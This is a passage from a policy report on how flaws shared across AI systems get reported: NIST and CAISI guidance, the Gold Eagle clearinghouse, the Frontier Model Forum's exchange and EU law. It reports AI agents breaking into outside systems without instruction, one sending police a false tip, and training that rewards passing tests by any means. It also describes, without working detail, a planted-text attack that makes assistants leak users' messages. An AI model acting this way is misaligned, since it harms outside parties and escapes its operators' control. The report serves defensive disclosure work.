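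NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, is more relevant to shared flaws. In the final 2025 edition, NIST classifies attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, with the aim of "establishing a common language", and notes that an attack developed on one model can work on another. The taxonomy doesn't cover whom to tell about such an attack, but its vocabulary still helps, because developers who use the same term for a flaw can see that they may have the same problem.

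### The Cyber AI Profile and CAISI's work on agents

In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST adds AI-specific advice to the outcomes and gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3.

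One outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is that "Processes for receiving, analyzing, and responding to vulnerability disclosures are established". The profile could therefore encourage companies to accept reports about AI as well as ordinary software. But a company could handle every report well without passing any on to a competitor.

The draft also leaves "AI" undefined so that readers can interpret it broadly. Participants at a January 2026 workshop called for a consistent taxonomy (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Comments on the draft closed that month. In August, NIST's web page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft, and there seems to be no final version yet.

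CAISI has worked on AI agents separately. In January 2026, it asked for comments by 9 March on security threats to agents, technical controls, ways to assess agents, safeguards during use and research priorities. Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, does not list flaw reporting among these topics, though commenters could raise it. The request was a step towards guidelines and contained no advice for companies.

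CAISI started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the initiative aims for organisations to adopt agents that are secure and can work together. Agents that work together need common protocols, and the dispute over MCP showed how a common protocol can leave many products with the same weakness. The initiative would be a natural place to decide what a protocol's maintainers owe the makers of products built on it. CAISI also tests companies' models and has privately reported flaws to the developers concerned.

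The most direct evidence of demand for guidance comes from three workshops that CAISI held in spring 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no guidance on reporting flaws and incidents. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Another asked when companies should pass information to their suppliers and when to their customers. The report was meant to document such gaps, so it does not answer these questions.

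### Reporting to the government and the public

NIST's most specific advice on reporting is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which it published with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It concerns "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks the limits its operator has set. Three of its ten voluntary practices deal with reporting.

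A company should first notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target. According to National Law Review, the company should also send timelines and transcripts to the response teams of those affected, and share lessons with model developers and firms that provide evaluations or infrastructure.

Besides making any legally required reports, the company should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA which system the agent broke into, what it did without permission, and why. Finally, it should give the public details where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

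Competitors could benefit from knowing why an agent misbehaved. If an agent attacked other systems because its training rewarded it for passing tests by any means, developers who train their agents similarly would want to know. The practice of sharing lessons with other companies might reach those developers. But the lessons would come after the investigation, not as an early warning, and a company could reasonably share them only with its business partners.

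The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guidance is not addressed to the victims. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation during training or evaluation, and about half affected an outside party. He counts more than 80 such cases. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

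His company sells security services, but the delays are a good reason to set a time limit. "As early as feasible" gives a company that is still investigating an excuse to wait. A short initial notice within a few days would let outsiders preserve logs that they might otherwise delete after 90 days.

He also criticises the definition of a control incident, which excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The agencies excluded these actions because an attacker who plants instructions is directing the agent. But as a result, the agencies' most detailed reporting advice does not cover a prompt injection that affects several companies' agents.

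### The plan to revise NIST's incident guide

NIST's main guide to handling security incidents is SP 800-61. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from 2012. It covers cybersecurity incidents in general, and Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that these can harm AI systems.

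The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to add AI to such guidance. NIST responded with a workshop on 14 May 2026. In an abstract NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their incident plans. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) considers SP 800-61 inadequate for AI because responders can't observe the reasons for a model's decisions and may be unable to control abnormal behaviour.

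In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident. An AI cybersecurity incident, such as prompt injection, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has caused harm in some other way, for example when the system helps with a bioweapon or encourages a user's delusions. They suggested that NIST might limit the second category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

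NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, in November. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse and malfunction. NIST writes that the existing process for responding to incidents "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". It also plans guidance on incidents involving training data, models, agents and the AI supply chain, but has set no deadlines.

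Applying the working definitions to a few examples shows where reports would go:

| Example | AI cybersecurity incident? | AI-induced incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds that planted text makes three companies' assistants leak messages, but nobody has used it | Only if an attack is imminent | No, there is no harm yet | No |
| An attacker uses the planted text to steal messages | Yes | No, the harm comes from a security breach | No, the attacker directed the assistant |
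| Someone uses a jailbreak to get help with a poison, and people are hurt | Probably not | Yes | No, the user directed the model |
| An agent under evaluation sends the police a false tip without instruction | No | Yes, if it causes harm | Yes |
| A model treats one group of job applicants unfairly | No | Perhaps, depending on which harms NIST includes | No |

The researcher in the top row has found the kind of flaw that coordinated disclosure is meant to handle, but such a flaw would usually fit none of the categories. SP 800-61 is about incidents, so revising it will not necessarily help people report flaws before anyone gets hurt.

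Another NIST plan may suit shared flaws better. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST may update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing information about cyber threats. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop, distinguishes a formal notice to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and others. A warning to a competitor is part of that exchange and needn't wait for an incident.

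NIST also plans a community of interest on incidents and a task group on agents within its AI consortium. The task group would bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations would have to agree to any rules on warning each other, but independent researchers also need a say in those rules because they find many of the flaws.

### A definition of a reportable flaw

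In a footnote to a CAISI report, Rao and colleagues quote a description of flaws as "conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or policy violations", which they attribute to South and colleagues. This description is close to FLARE-AI's definition, and NIST could adopt it as a definition without requiring that harm has already occurred.

The best reason to do so is that a reporter often can't tell which of NIST's categories applies. Suppose an assistant shows one user another user's messages. This is a cybersecurity incident if planted text caused it, but it could be a malfunction if it happened during an ordinary conversation. Both may result from the same decision to give the assistant access to too many messages, and the developer needs the report in either case.

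On the other hand, "undesirable effects" could include almost any bad answer. A developer with millions of users can't investigate each one. Companies that exclude jailbreaks and invented facts from their bounty programmes would also have little reason to follow such a broad definition.

NIST could keep the broad definition and add a narrower test for flaws that require action. For example, the reporter might have to show that the behaviour recurs and either breaks a stated policy or could cause serious harm. The test should not require the behaviour to occur often, since a rare failure can matter a great deal in a system that millions of people use.

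### A common report format

Participants at the May workshop recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. Rao and colleagues cite research that found each database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. With a common format, developers could compare reports and see that several people had found the same flaw. FLARE-AI offers such a format, but developers and agencies would be more likely to build it into their systems if NIST endorsed it.

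The main argument against a NIST format is that it could become another form alongside the existing ones, because MITRE, CISA and the developers have no obligation to give up theirs. NIST could reduce this risk by starting from FLARE-AI's fields and publishing a table that matches them to the fields in the existing forms, so that software can convert between them.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the prompts and logs that help a developer reproduce a flaw may contain a customer's medical details or a company's secrets. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants noticed this conflict. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that companies may legally need consent to share logs that contain personal data, and that even timestamps can help someone identify a user.

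It would therefore make sense to divide the report in two. The part for all recipients would include the affected models and versions, the type of flaw, the number of attempts and successes, and the planned publication date. Only those who have to reproduce the flaw would get the conversations and logs. This would also limit the damage if a recipient leaked their copy.

### Names for models and versions

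A warning about a model is useful only to companies that know they use it. One participant in CAISI's workshops complained of a lack of web standards "for discovering AI-enabled sites or the models they use". Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers often don't know how others use their models unless the companies deploying them share that information.

NIST could define a standard format for model names that gives the developer, the model and a version or date. Products could display the name or include it with each reply. In the FLARE-AI example, Mara would then have known which of Cedar's models she had tested. NIST is already revising its rules for product names in the NVD, so it could cover model names at the same time.

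But a provider can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model, by adjusting a filter or the hidden instructions that the model receives. If the name covers only the model, it will stay the same when this happens. If it covers everything, it may change several times a day, too often for most people to track. Companies may also want to keep their suppliers secret, and a public list of which sites use which model would help attackers find targets.

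Putting a date and version in the reply itself seems a reasonable compromise. The reporter could copy them, and the provider could use them to work out which filters and instructions were active at that time. This would help most when many products use the same model. It would not reveal that two differently named models respond to the same jailbreak because of similar training.

### A severity scale beyond security

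The scoring system in the NVD can give a score of 0 to a jailbreak that helps someone prepare a poison. A scale that included injury, discrimination and other harms would give developers a reason to deal with such flaws sooner. It could also include the number of providers affected, which Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks leaves out.

Suppose 10,000 users of each company's assistant opened Mara's spreadsheet. At the success rates she measured, the attack should work against about 8,000 of Alder's users, 5,500 of Birch's and 2,000 of Cedar's. Cedar might consider the flaw a low priority because it affects fewer of its users than of the other companies'. A coordinator would see about 15,500 leaks from one cause and have good reason to press all three companies.

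This is difficult because people disagree about how to compare harms. The Inspector General's specialists rarely chose identical ratings even for ordinary vulnerabilities, where the possible damage is much better defined. Adding bias or emotional harm would probably make their ratings less consistent. It would also expose NIST to political pressure. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to work on AI incidents, but also to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework.

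NIST would do better to rate the type of harm, the number of affected systems and the success rate separately than to combine them into a single score. A hospital and a games company could then set different priorities from the same report. Researchers can measure the number of affected systems and the success rate fairly objectively, so NIST could begin with those and leave the comparison of harms for later.

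### Rules for telling many parties

NIST could also write down who should warn whom. If a flaw is in shared code, the person who finds it would tell the maintainers, who would warn the largest users. If an attack works on models from several developers, the finder would send the evidence to all of them or to a coordinator. A developer that receives a report about its own model would check whether the cause could exist elsewhere and tell the reporter if it did not intend to warn anyone else.

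This would address a problem that Longpre and colleagues found, which is that developers fix their own models but rarely inform competitors. Researchers could also point to a NIST document when a company's confidentiality terms prevented them from telling a second developer.

One objection to NIST writing guidance is that it has no experience of running cases, and FIRST and CERT/CC already publish guides on multi-party disclosure. Those guides mostly assume that each vendor can check its own product for a known defect. NIST could add AI-specific guidance, such as how many times to test each model for a flaw and what to do when a fix works only some of the time.

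The more serious objection is that such rules would increase the number of people who know about an unfixed flaw. A developer may reasonably fear that a rival will leak the information or use it in advertising. The rules would need to let the developer warn others through a coordinator, without revealing its name or unnecessary technical detail. They would also need an exception for flaws that a recipient could easily use in an attack.

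### Would companies follow the guidance?

NIST can't make any company report a flaw. Its AI Risk Management Framework has recommended since January 2023 that organisations give users a way to report problems, but more than two years later Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of AI companies. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make federal AI safety standards mandatory and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

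Even so, other organisations often build on what NIST writes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, has a section on alignment with SP 800-61. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, draws on SP 800-61 and the AI Risk Management Framework. The plan still uses the title of the older edition of SP 800-61, which suggests that a mistake in NIST's guidance could remain in other organisations' plans long after NIST corrects it.

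Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. These effects depend on precise wording, because a court or an insurer can check whether a company sent a notice within five days much more easily than whether it communicated with "relevant AI actors".

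NIST may not have the staff to write all this soon. Four of the eight people who wrote CAISI's report on monitoring had left NIST by the time it came out. The last revision of SP 800-61 took more than twelve years. But the October practices appeared five months after the May workshop, so NIST can work quickly on a short document with a narrow subject. A two-page report format is therefore more realistic in the near future than a complete system for classifying AI harms.

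Political direction could help or hinder the work. The AI Action Plan gave NIST a clear reason to write about incidents, and Cantwell and Rounds come from different parties. But priorities can change quickly. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match directives from the commerce secretary and the Action Plan, according to Edwards. Developers may hesitate to redesign their reporting systems around guidance that the next set of directives could reverse. An existing format such as FLARE-AI's would carry less of this risk, because others could keep using it if NIST withdrew its support.

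Government purchasing may be the fastest way to get companies to follow the guidance. Participants at the May workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence, and notification clauses. Since March 2026, CAISI has worked with the General Services Administration, which buys products and services for federal agencies, on ways to evaluate AI systems. Together they could draft a clause requiring suppliers to accept flaw reports in a common format, name the model behind their product, and pass warnings on to the model's developer. The clause would bind only companies that sell to the government, but these include many of the largest AI developers.

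## Gold Eagle and the developers' own exchange: clearinghouses for vulnerabilities

NIST can recommend who should warn whom, but someone has to receive the reports and pass them on. In July 2026, the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to do this for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which AI tools now find in large numbers. A separate 2025 agreement lets six large developers tell each other about flaws in AI models through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

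### What the executive order asks for

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to set up the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings, prioritize repairs and help distribute patches.

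NIST has no role in this part of the order. It appears only in the next section, on AI models with advanced hacking abilities. That section lists NIST's director among several officials to consult about a classified test of those abilities and a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, and the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies to consult on that decision. NIST will probably see Gold Eagle's findings mainly as new records in the NVD, the database whose future NIST opened to public comment in August.

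The government announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War among the agencies behind it but named no participating companies. The Treasury manages the programme, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Anthropic has said it would take part, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

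The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Suppose an AI tool discovers that an open-source inference server uses pickle to unpack data from strangers, the mistake behind ShadowMQ. The government has published few details of the process, but the report would probably go through these steps:

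1. The finder submits the report through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling cases. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that finders can do this anonymously or leave contact details.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether the vulnerability is real.
3. It looks for duplicates, since several teams may have used similar AI models on the same program.
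4. It ranks the report against others, so that the most dangerous vulnerabilities get attention first.
5. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a VINCE case, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The coordinators then contact the server's maintainers.
6. The maintainers write a fix, and Gold Eagle helps get it to the agencies and companies that run the server.

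Ranking is difficult because a vulnerability can be worse than it looks. In October, Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said his team had used an AI model to turn a relatively minor flaw that could only disrupt a service into one that let an attacker run code. MeriTalk reports that he advised agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and on vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. The government has not disclosed what criteria Gold Eagle uses, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*.

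Gold Eagle also cannot force anyone to write or install a patch. A separate CISA directive requires federal agencies to fix critical vulnerabilities in as little as three days, but the volunteers who maintain an open-source project have no such duty.

People reporting flaws may also have trouble working out where to send them. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that CISA would launch a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use the new platform, although the old one still reaches CERT/CC. The notice doesn't mention Gold Eagle, so someone who relied on the July announcements could send a report to the wrong platform.

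Gold Eagle also tries to prevent duplicates earlier, by coordinating who scans which software. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubts this will work, because researchers outside the programme will keep scanning whatever they want. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she suggests coordinating the government's own scans is more realistic.

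### Can a flaw in an AI system enter?

The government built Gold Eagle for software vulnerabilities that AI tools find, not for flaws in AI systems. The two overlap when the vulnerable software is part of an AI product. An inference server has maintainers, versions and patches like any other program, so it fits the order well. If Gold Eagle had existed in October 2024, it could have taken Oligo's report on Llama Stack and used AI tools to look for the same unsafe code in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, months before those projects published their advisories. But no public description of Gold Eagle includes a commitment to search other projects after a report about one.

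It is less clear whether a flaw in a model's behaviour would qualify. The Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse as a place for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". In *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), the Washington research institute FDD expects companies to share information about "model behavior". But the order's instructions for the clearinghouse mention only software vulnerabilities and their patches.

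CISA's description doesn't settle the question either. CISA says Gold Eagle handles "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which describes how someone found a vulnerability, not what kind of system has it. For "traditional vulnerability disclosure", CISA tells people to keep using VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Mara, the invented researcher who found a spreadsheet attack on three companies' assistants, would probably have to use VINCE if she had found the attack by hand.

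That route can cover more AI flaws. The law that CISA cites for its disclosure programme defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat "a security control". Mara's attack probably meets this definition, because it gets around the controls that keep a user's messages private. A jailbreak meets it only if training a model to refuse requests counts as a security control, and developers disagree about that. A biased model usually wouldn't meet it, because bias doesn't help anyone defeat a control.

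The programme covers services as well as products, so a hosted chatbot can qualify. But the law gives CISA authority over vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", so the case for including a hospital's chatbot is stronger than the case for including a furniture shop's.

CERT/CC's 2025 notes on jailbreaks are better evidence than any definition, because its coordinators accepted those cases. Gold Eagle's automated checks could still be an obstacle. A test program either runs a command on an inference server or it doesn't, whereas Mara's attack worked in only 4 of 20 attempts on Cedar's model. At that rate, a check that made three attempts would miss the flaw about half the time.

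Removing duplicates is also harder for model behaviour. Reports about the same line of code clearly belong together, but it can be hard to tell whether two jailbreaks with completely different wording exploit the same weakness. If Gold Eagle wrongly merged the reports of two jailbreaks, a developer might block one jailbreak and never hear of the other.

### Results so far

At the launch in July, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. On 28 October, Gazlay said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the incoming reports. The government doesn't seem to have published how many reports have arrived, how many vulnerabilities companies have fixed as a result, or whether any of them concerned an AI model.

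Hundreds of thousands of cases would be several times the roughly 67,000 records that the CVE programme published between January and mid-September 2026. AI tools could plausibly produce that many cases. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and other companies use AI to look for vulnerabilities in important software. They found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in the first month, according to FDD.

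Even very effective sorting would leave a lot of work for people. If 200,000 reports arrived in a year and software rejected or merged 95% of them, the coordinators would still have 10,000 to deal with, or about 40 every working day. Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts for a programme of this size. A flood of ordinary bugs could leave CERT/CC with even less time for a weakness that several chatbots share.

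Moussouris also wants the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will know whether the clearinghouse helped. The average time between a report and a fix and the share of affected projects that received a warning would be a good start.

### Confidentiality and legal protection

A company that reports an unfixed vulnerability needs to know who will see it. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions that the launch left open, including how long findings will stay within the programme before the public learns of them, and whether a software company that finds a vulnerability through the programme may warn its own customers. If it may not, a customer outside Gold Eagle could be in the same position as the smaller cloud companies were before Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed.

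Companies may also worry that the NSA will want to keep some vulnerabilities secret for spying. Reports made to CISA's own disclosure programme are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The order doesn't mention the process, so it is unclear whether the exemption also covers vulnerabilities that reach Gold Eagle by another route.

Companies get much of their legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act protects companies from antitrust liability when they share cybersecurity information with each other. It also exempts shared information from freedom of information requests and lets companies keep their trade secret protection and legal privilege when they share. Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

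But Congress has been renewing the Act for only a few months at a time. It lapsed in October 2025, returned in November, lapsed again early in 2026 and then ran until the end of September. The latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In early November, the Senate had not begun debating its version.

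Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a long renewal of the information sharing law. Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants the law to address his concerns about free speech. The administration has asked for a ten-year renewal. In a July letter, several industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law.

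If the Act lapsed again, Gold Eagle could stay open, but companies' lawyers might advise against contributing. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contracts could provide some protection instead. A contract could keep information confidential between the government and a participant, but couldn't protect the participant from lawsuits by others.

Renewing the Act might not be enough for AI flaws. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Mara's attack steals data, so evidence of it would probably count as an indicator. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a poison may not count, because it needn't threaten any computer system. FDD therefore wants Congress to create comparable protection for sharing AI-related vulnerabilities.

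The order offers individual researchers little reassurance. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally, and it doesn't mention good-faith research.

### The danger of one store of unfixed flaws

Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The Congressional Research Service sees a similar risk in concentrating sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems. VINCE held unfixed vulnerabilities before Gold Eagle, but a break-in would reveal far more if the platform held hundreds of thousands of cases.

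Unlike FLARE-AI, Gold Eagle has to keep some record of earlier reports to recognise duplicates. It could still reduce the danger by deleting working attack code once the vendor has it and keeping only short descriptions. FDD, which supports Gold Eagle, recommends strict access controls and continuous monitoring from the start. The government has not said publicly what protections it uses, so outsiders can't judge whether they are adequate.

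### Should the government run a clearinghouse?

Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector is "doing a great job" and that the government need not step in. Several similar programmes already exist for open-source software, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, the security company Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) goes further, arguing that a state-run clearinghouse would give the government more insight into companies' private algorithms and model weights. It argues instead for decentralised disclosure under widely accepted standards, led by the AI industry.

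CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private programmes rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects it to help local governments and other small operators that can't find vulnerabilities on their own. Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, doubts that people will report to the clearinghouse first, but thinks government has an important role in telling people about vulnerabilities and what to do about them.

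The critics seem right that the government can add little to finding vulnerabilities, since private companies already have the best AI tools and most finders will report directly to the vendor. The government can add more to warnings, because it knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can reach small water companies that belong to none of the private programmes.

Putting the Treasury in charge is harder to defend. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which may explain the choice. But Moussouris points out that researchers and vendors have built trust with CERT/CC and CISA over decades, and that the Treasury has no such relationships. Researchers who distrust the programme can report elsewhere.

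### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers' own exchange deals mainly with jailbreaks and other model flaws, which fit Gold Eagle poorly. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023. In June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

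All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in advanced models, including jailbreaks and tampering with training data
- threats, such as people trying to gain access to a model or the methods they use
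- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help with chemical or biological weapons

The agreement's scope is deliberately narrow because the Forum wants to reduce serious risks to national security and public safety. A member would have little reason to use it for a chatbot that invents facts. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

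The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and fixing the recipient's own systems. None expressly covers warning a customer or a developer outside the Forum. These limits probably make members more willing to share, because rivals aren't allowed to use the information to improve their products in other ways. But they could also prevent a warning from reaching a smaller company whose system has the same flaw.

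In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. This is the best public evidence against Longpre and colleagues' finding that developers rarely pass reports to competitors, but it is weak because it comes from the organisation that runs the exchange and doesn't identify any flaws, count the warnings or report how quickly anyone acted on them. The online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

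The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been a good test of the Forum's agreement, which covers jailbreaks. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, and Anthropic are both members. There seems to be no public account of whether Amazon used the Forum's channel or the other members received a warning. US officials soon heard about the jailbreak, so the agreement did not keep it between the companies.

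Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that the agreement has not removed all legal doubts. He advised favoring important information over volume, which suits an exchange among six companies better than a clearinghouse that anyone can report to.

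### Who doesn't receive the warnings

Neither channel reaches everyone who might have to fix a shared flaw. The table compares how they would probably treat four examples.

| Flaw | Gold Eagle | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code in an open-source inference server | Yes, this is the kind of vulnerability the order describes | Perhaps, if it endangers members' models, but the server's maintainers are not part of the exchange |
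| Planted text that makes several assistants leak messages | Possibly, more likely as an ordinary VINCE case | Probably, if members consider the risk serious enough |
| A jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Yes |
| A model that is biased against a group of people | No | Probably not |

CERT/CC's jailbreak note of April 2025 named eight services. Five belong to Forum members, but Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI are not in the Forum. If one of the five members had found the jailbreaks and reported them only through the Forum's channel, those three companies would have received no warning. Companies running their own copies of Meta's models would also have depended on Meta to pass on what it learned, and it is unclear whether the agreement would have allowed that.

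Independent researchers are not members of the exchange either, although they find many of the flaws. A researcher can report a jailbreak to one member but has no public way to check whether that member tells the others. Reporting to CERT/CC as well would be safer, because its coordinators can contact non-members.

The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. It is also exploring what it could share with governments. In its progress update, the Forum mentions channels for other relevant parties "as needed" but doesn't specifically promise access for open-source maintainers or independent researchers.

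More members would mean more warnings but also more chances of a leak, as in any embargo. The Forum could avoid some of that risk by sending a non-member only the warning that concerns its own model. It would need permission from the company that shared the flaw, so the agreement could let members mark in advance which reports the Forum may pass on.

The Forum keeps its exchange separate from official reporting, and its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop state that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It fears that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a flaw also obliges them to tell a regulator. That concern is reasonable for early and uncertain findings. Secrecy is harder to justify once a member has confirmed a serious flaw in several companies' models, because users of those models can't protect themselves from a problem that only the six members know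 about.

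## European law: when reporting a shared flaw is a duty

Joining Gold Eagle or the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, but European Union law requires companies to report some flaws. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. From December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever maintains that component. Article 14 already requires manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are using a vulnerability in their products.

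### Telling whoever maintains the component

Article 13(6) covers every component of a product, including free open-source ones. The manufacturer must also address the vulnerability in its own product, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code with the component's maintainer. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

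The inference server SGLang had several published but unpatched vulnerabilities in July 2026. If a company that sells a product built on SGLang found another, Article 13(6) would require it to tell the maintainers and fix its own product, even if the maintainers ignored the report as they ignored CERT/CC's. The Act would also settle part of the dispute over MCP. It makes a company responsible for the security of its whole product, so the company couldn't leave a settings page open to attack on the grounds that Anthropic considers the kit's behaviour intentional.

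But Article 13(6) doesn't require the company to tell other users of SGLang, or the maintainers of vLLM, whose code SGLang had copied. Article 24 comes a little closer. It covers "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards will need a policy that promotes sharing information about vulnerabilities within the open-source community. That might encourage one project to warn another, but it doesn't require this, and authorities can't fine stewards.

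Manufacturers will also have to list at least the top-level components of their software. National authorities may request these lists to study how much Europe depends on particular components, but they can share only anonymised totals with the joint group that runs the study. So the group might learn that hundreds of products use pyzmq, the messaging library in the ShadowMQ case, but not which companies to warn.

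### Reporting attacks to the authorities

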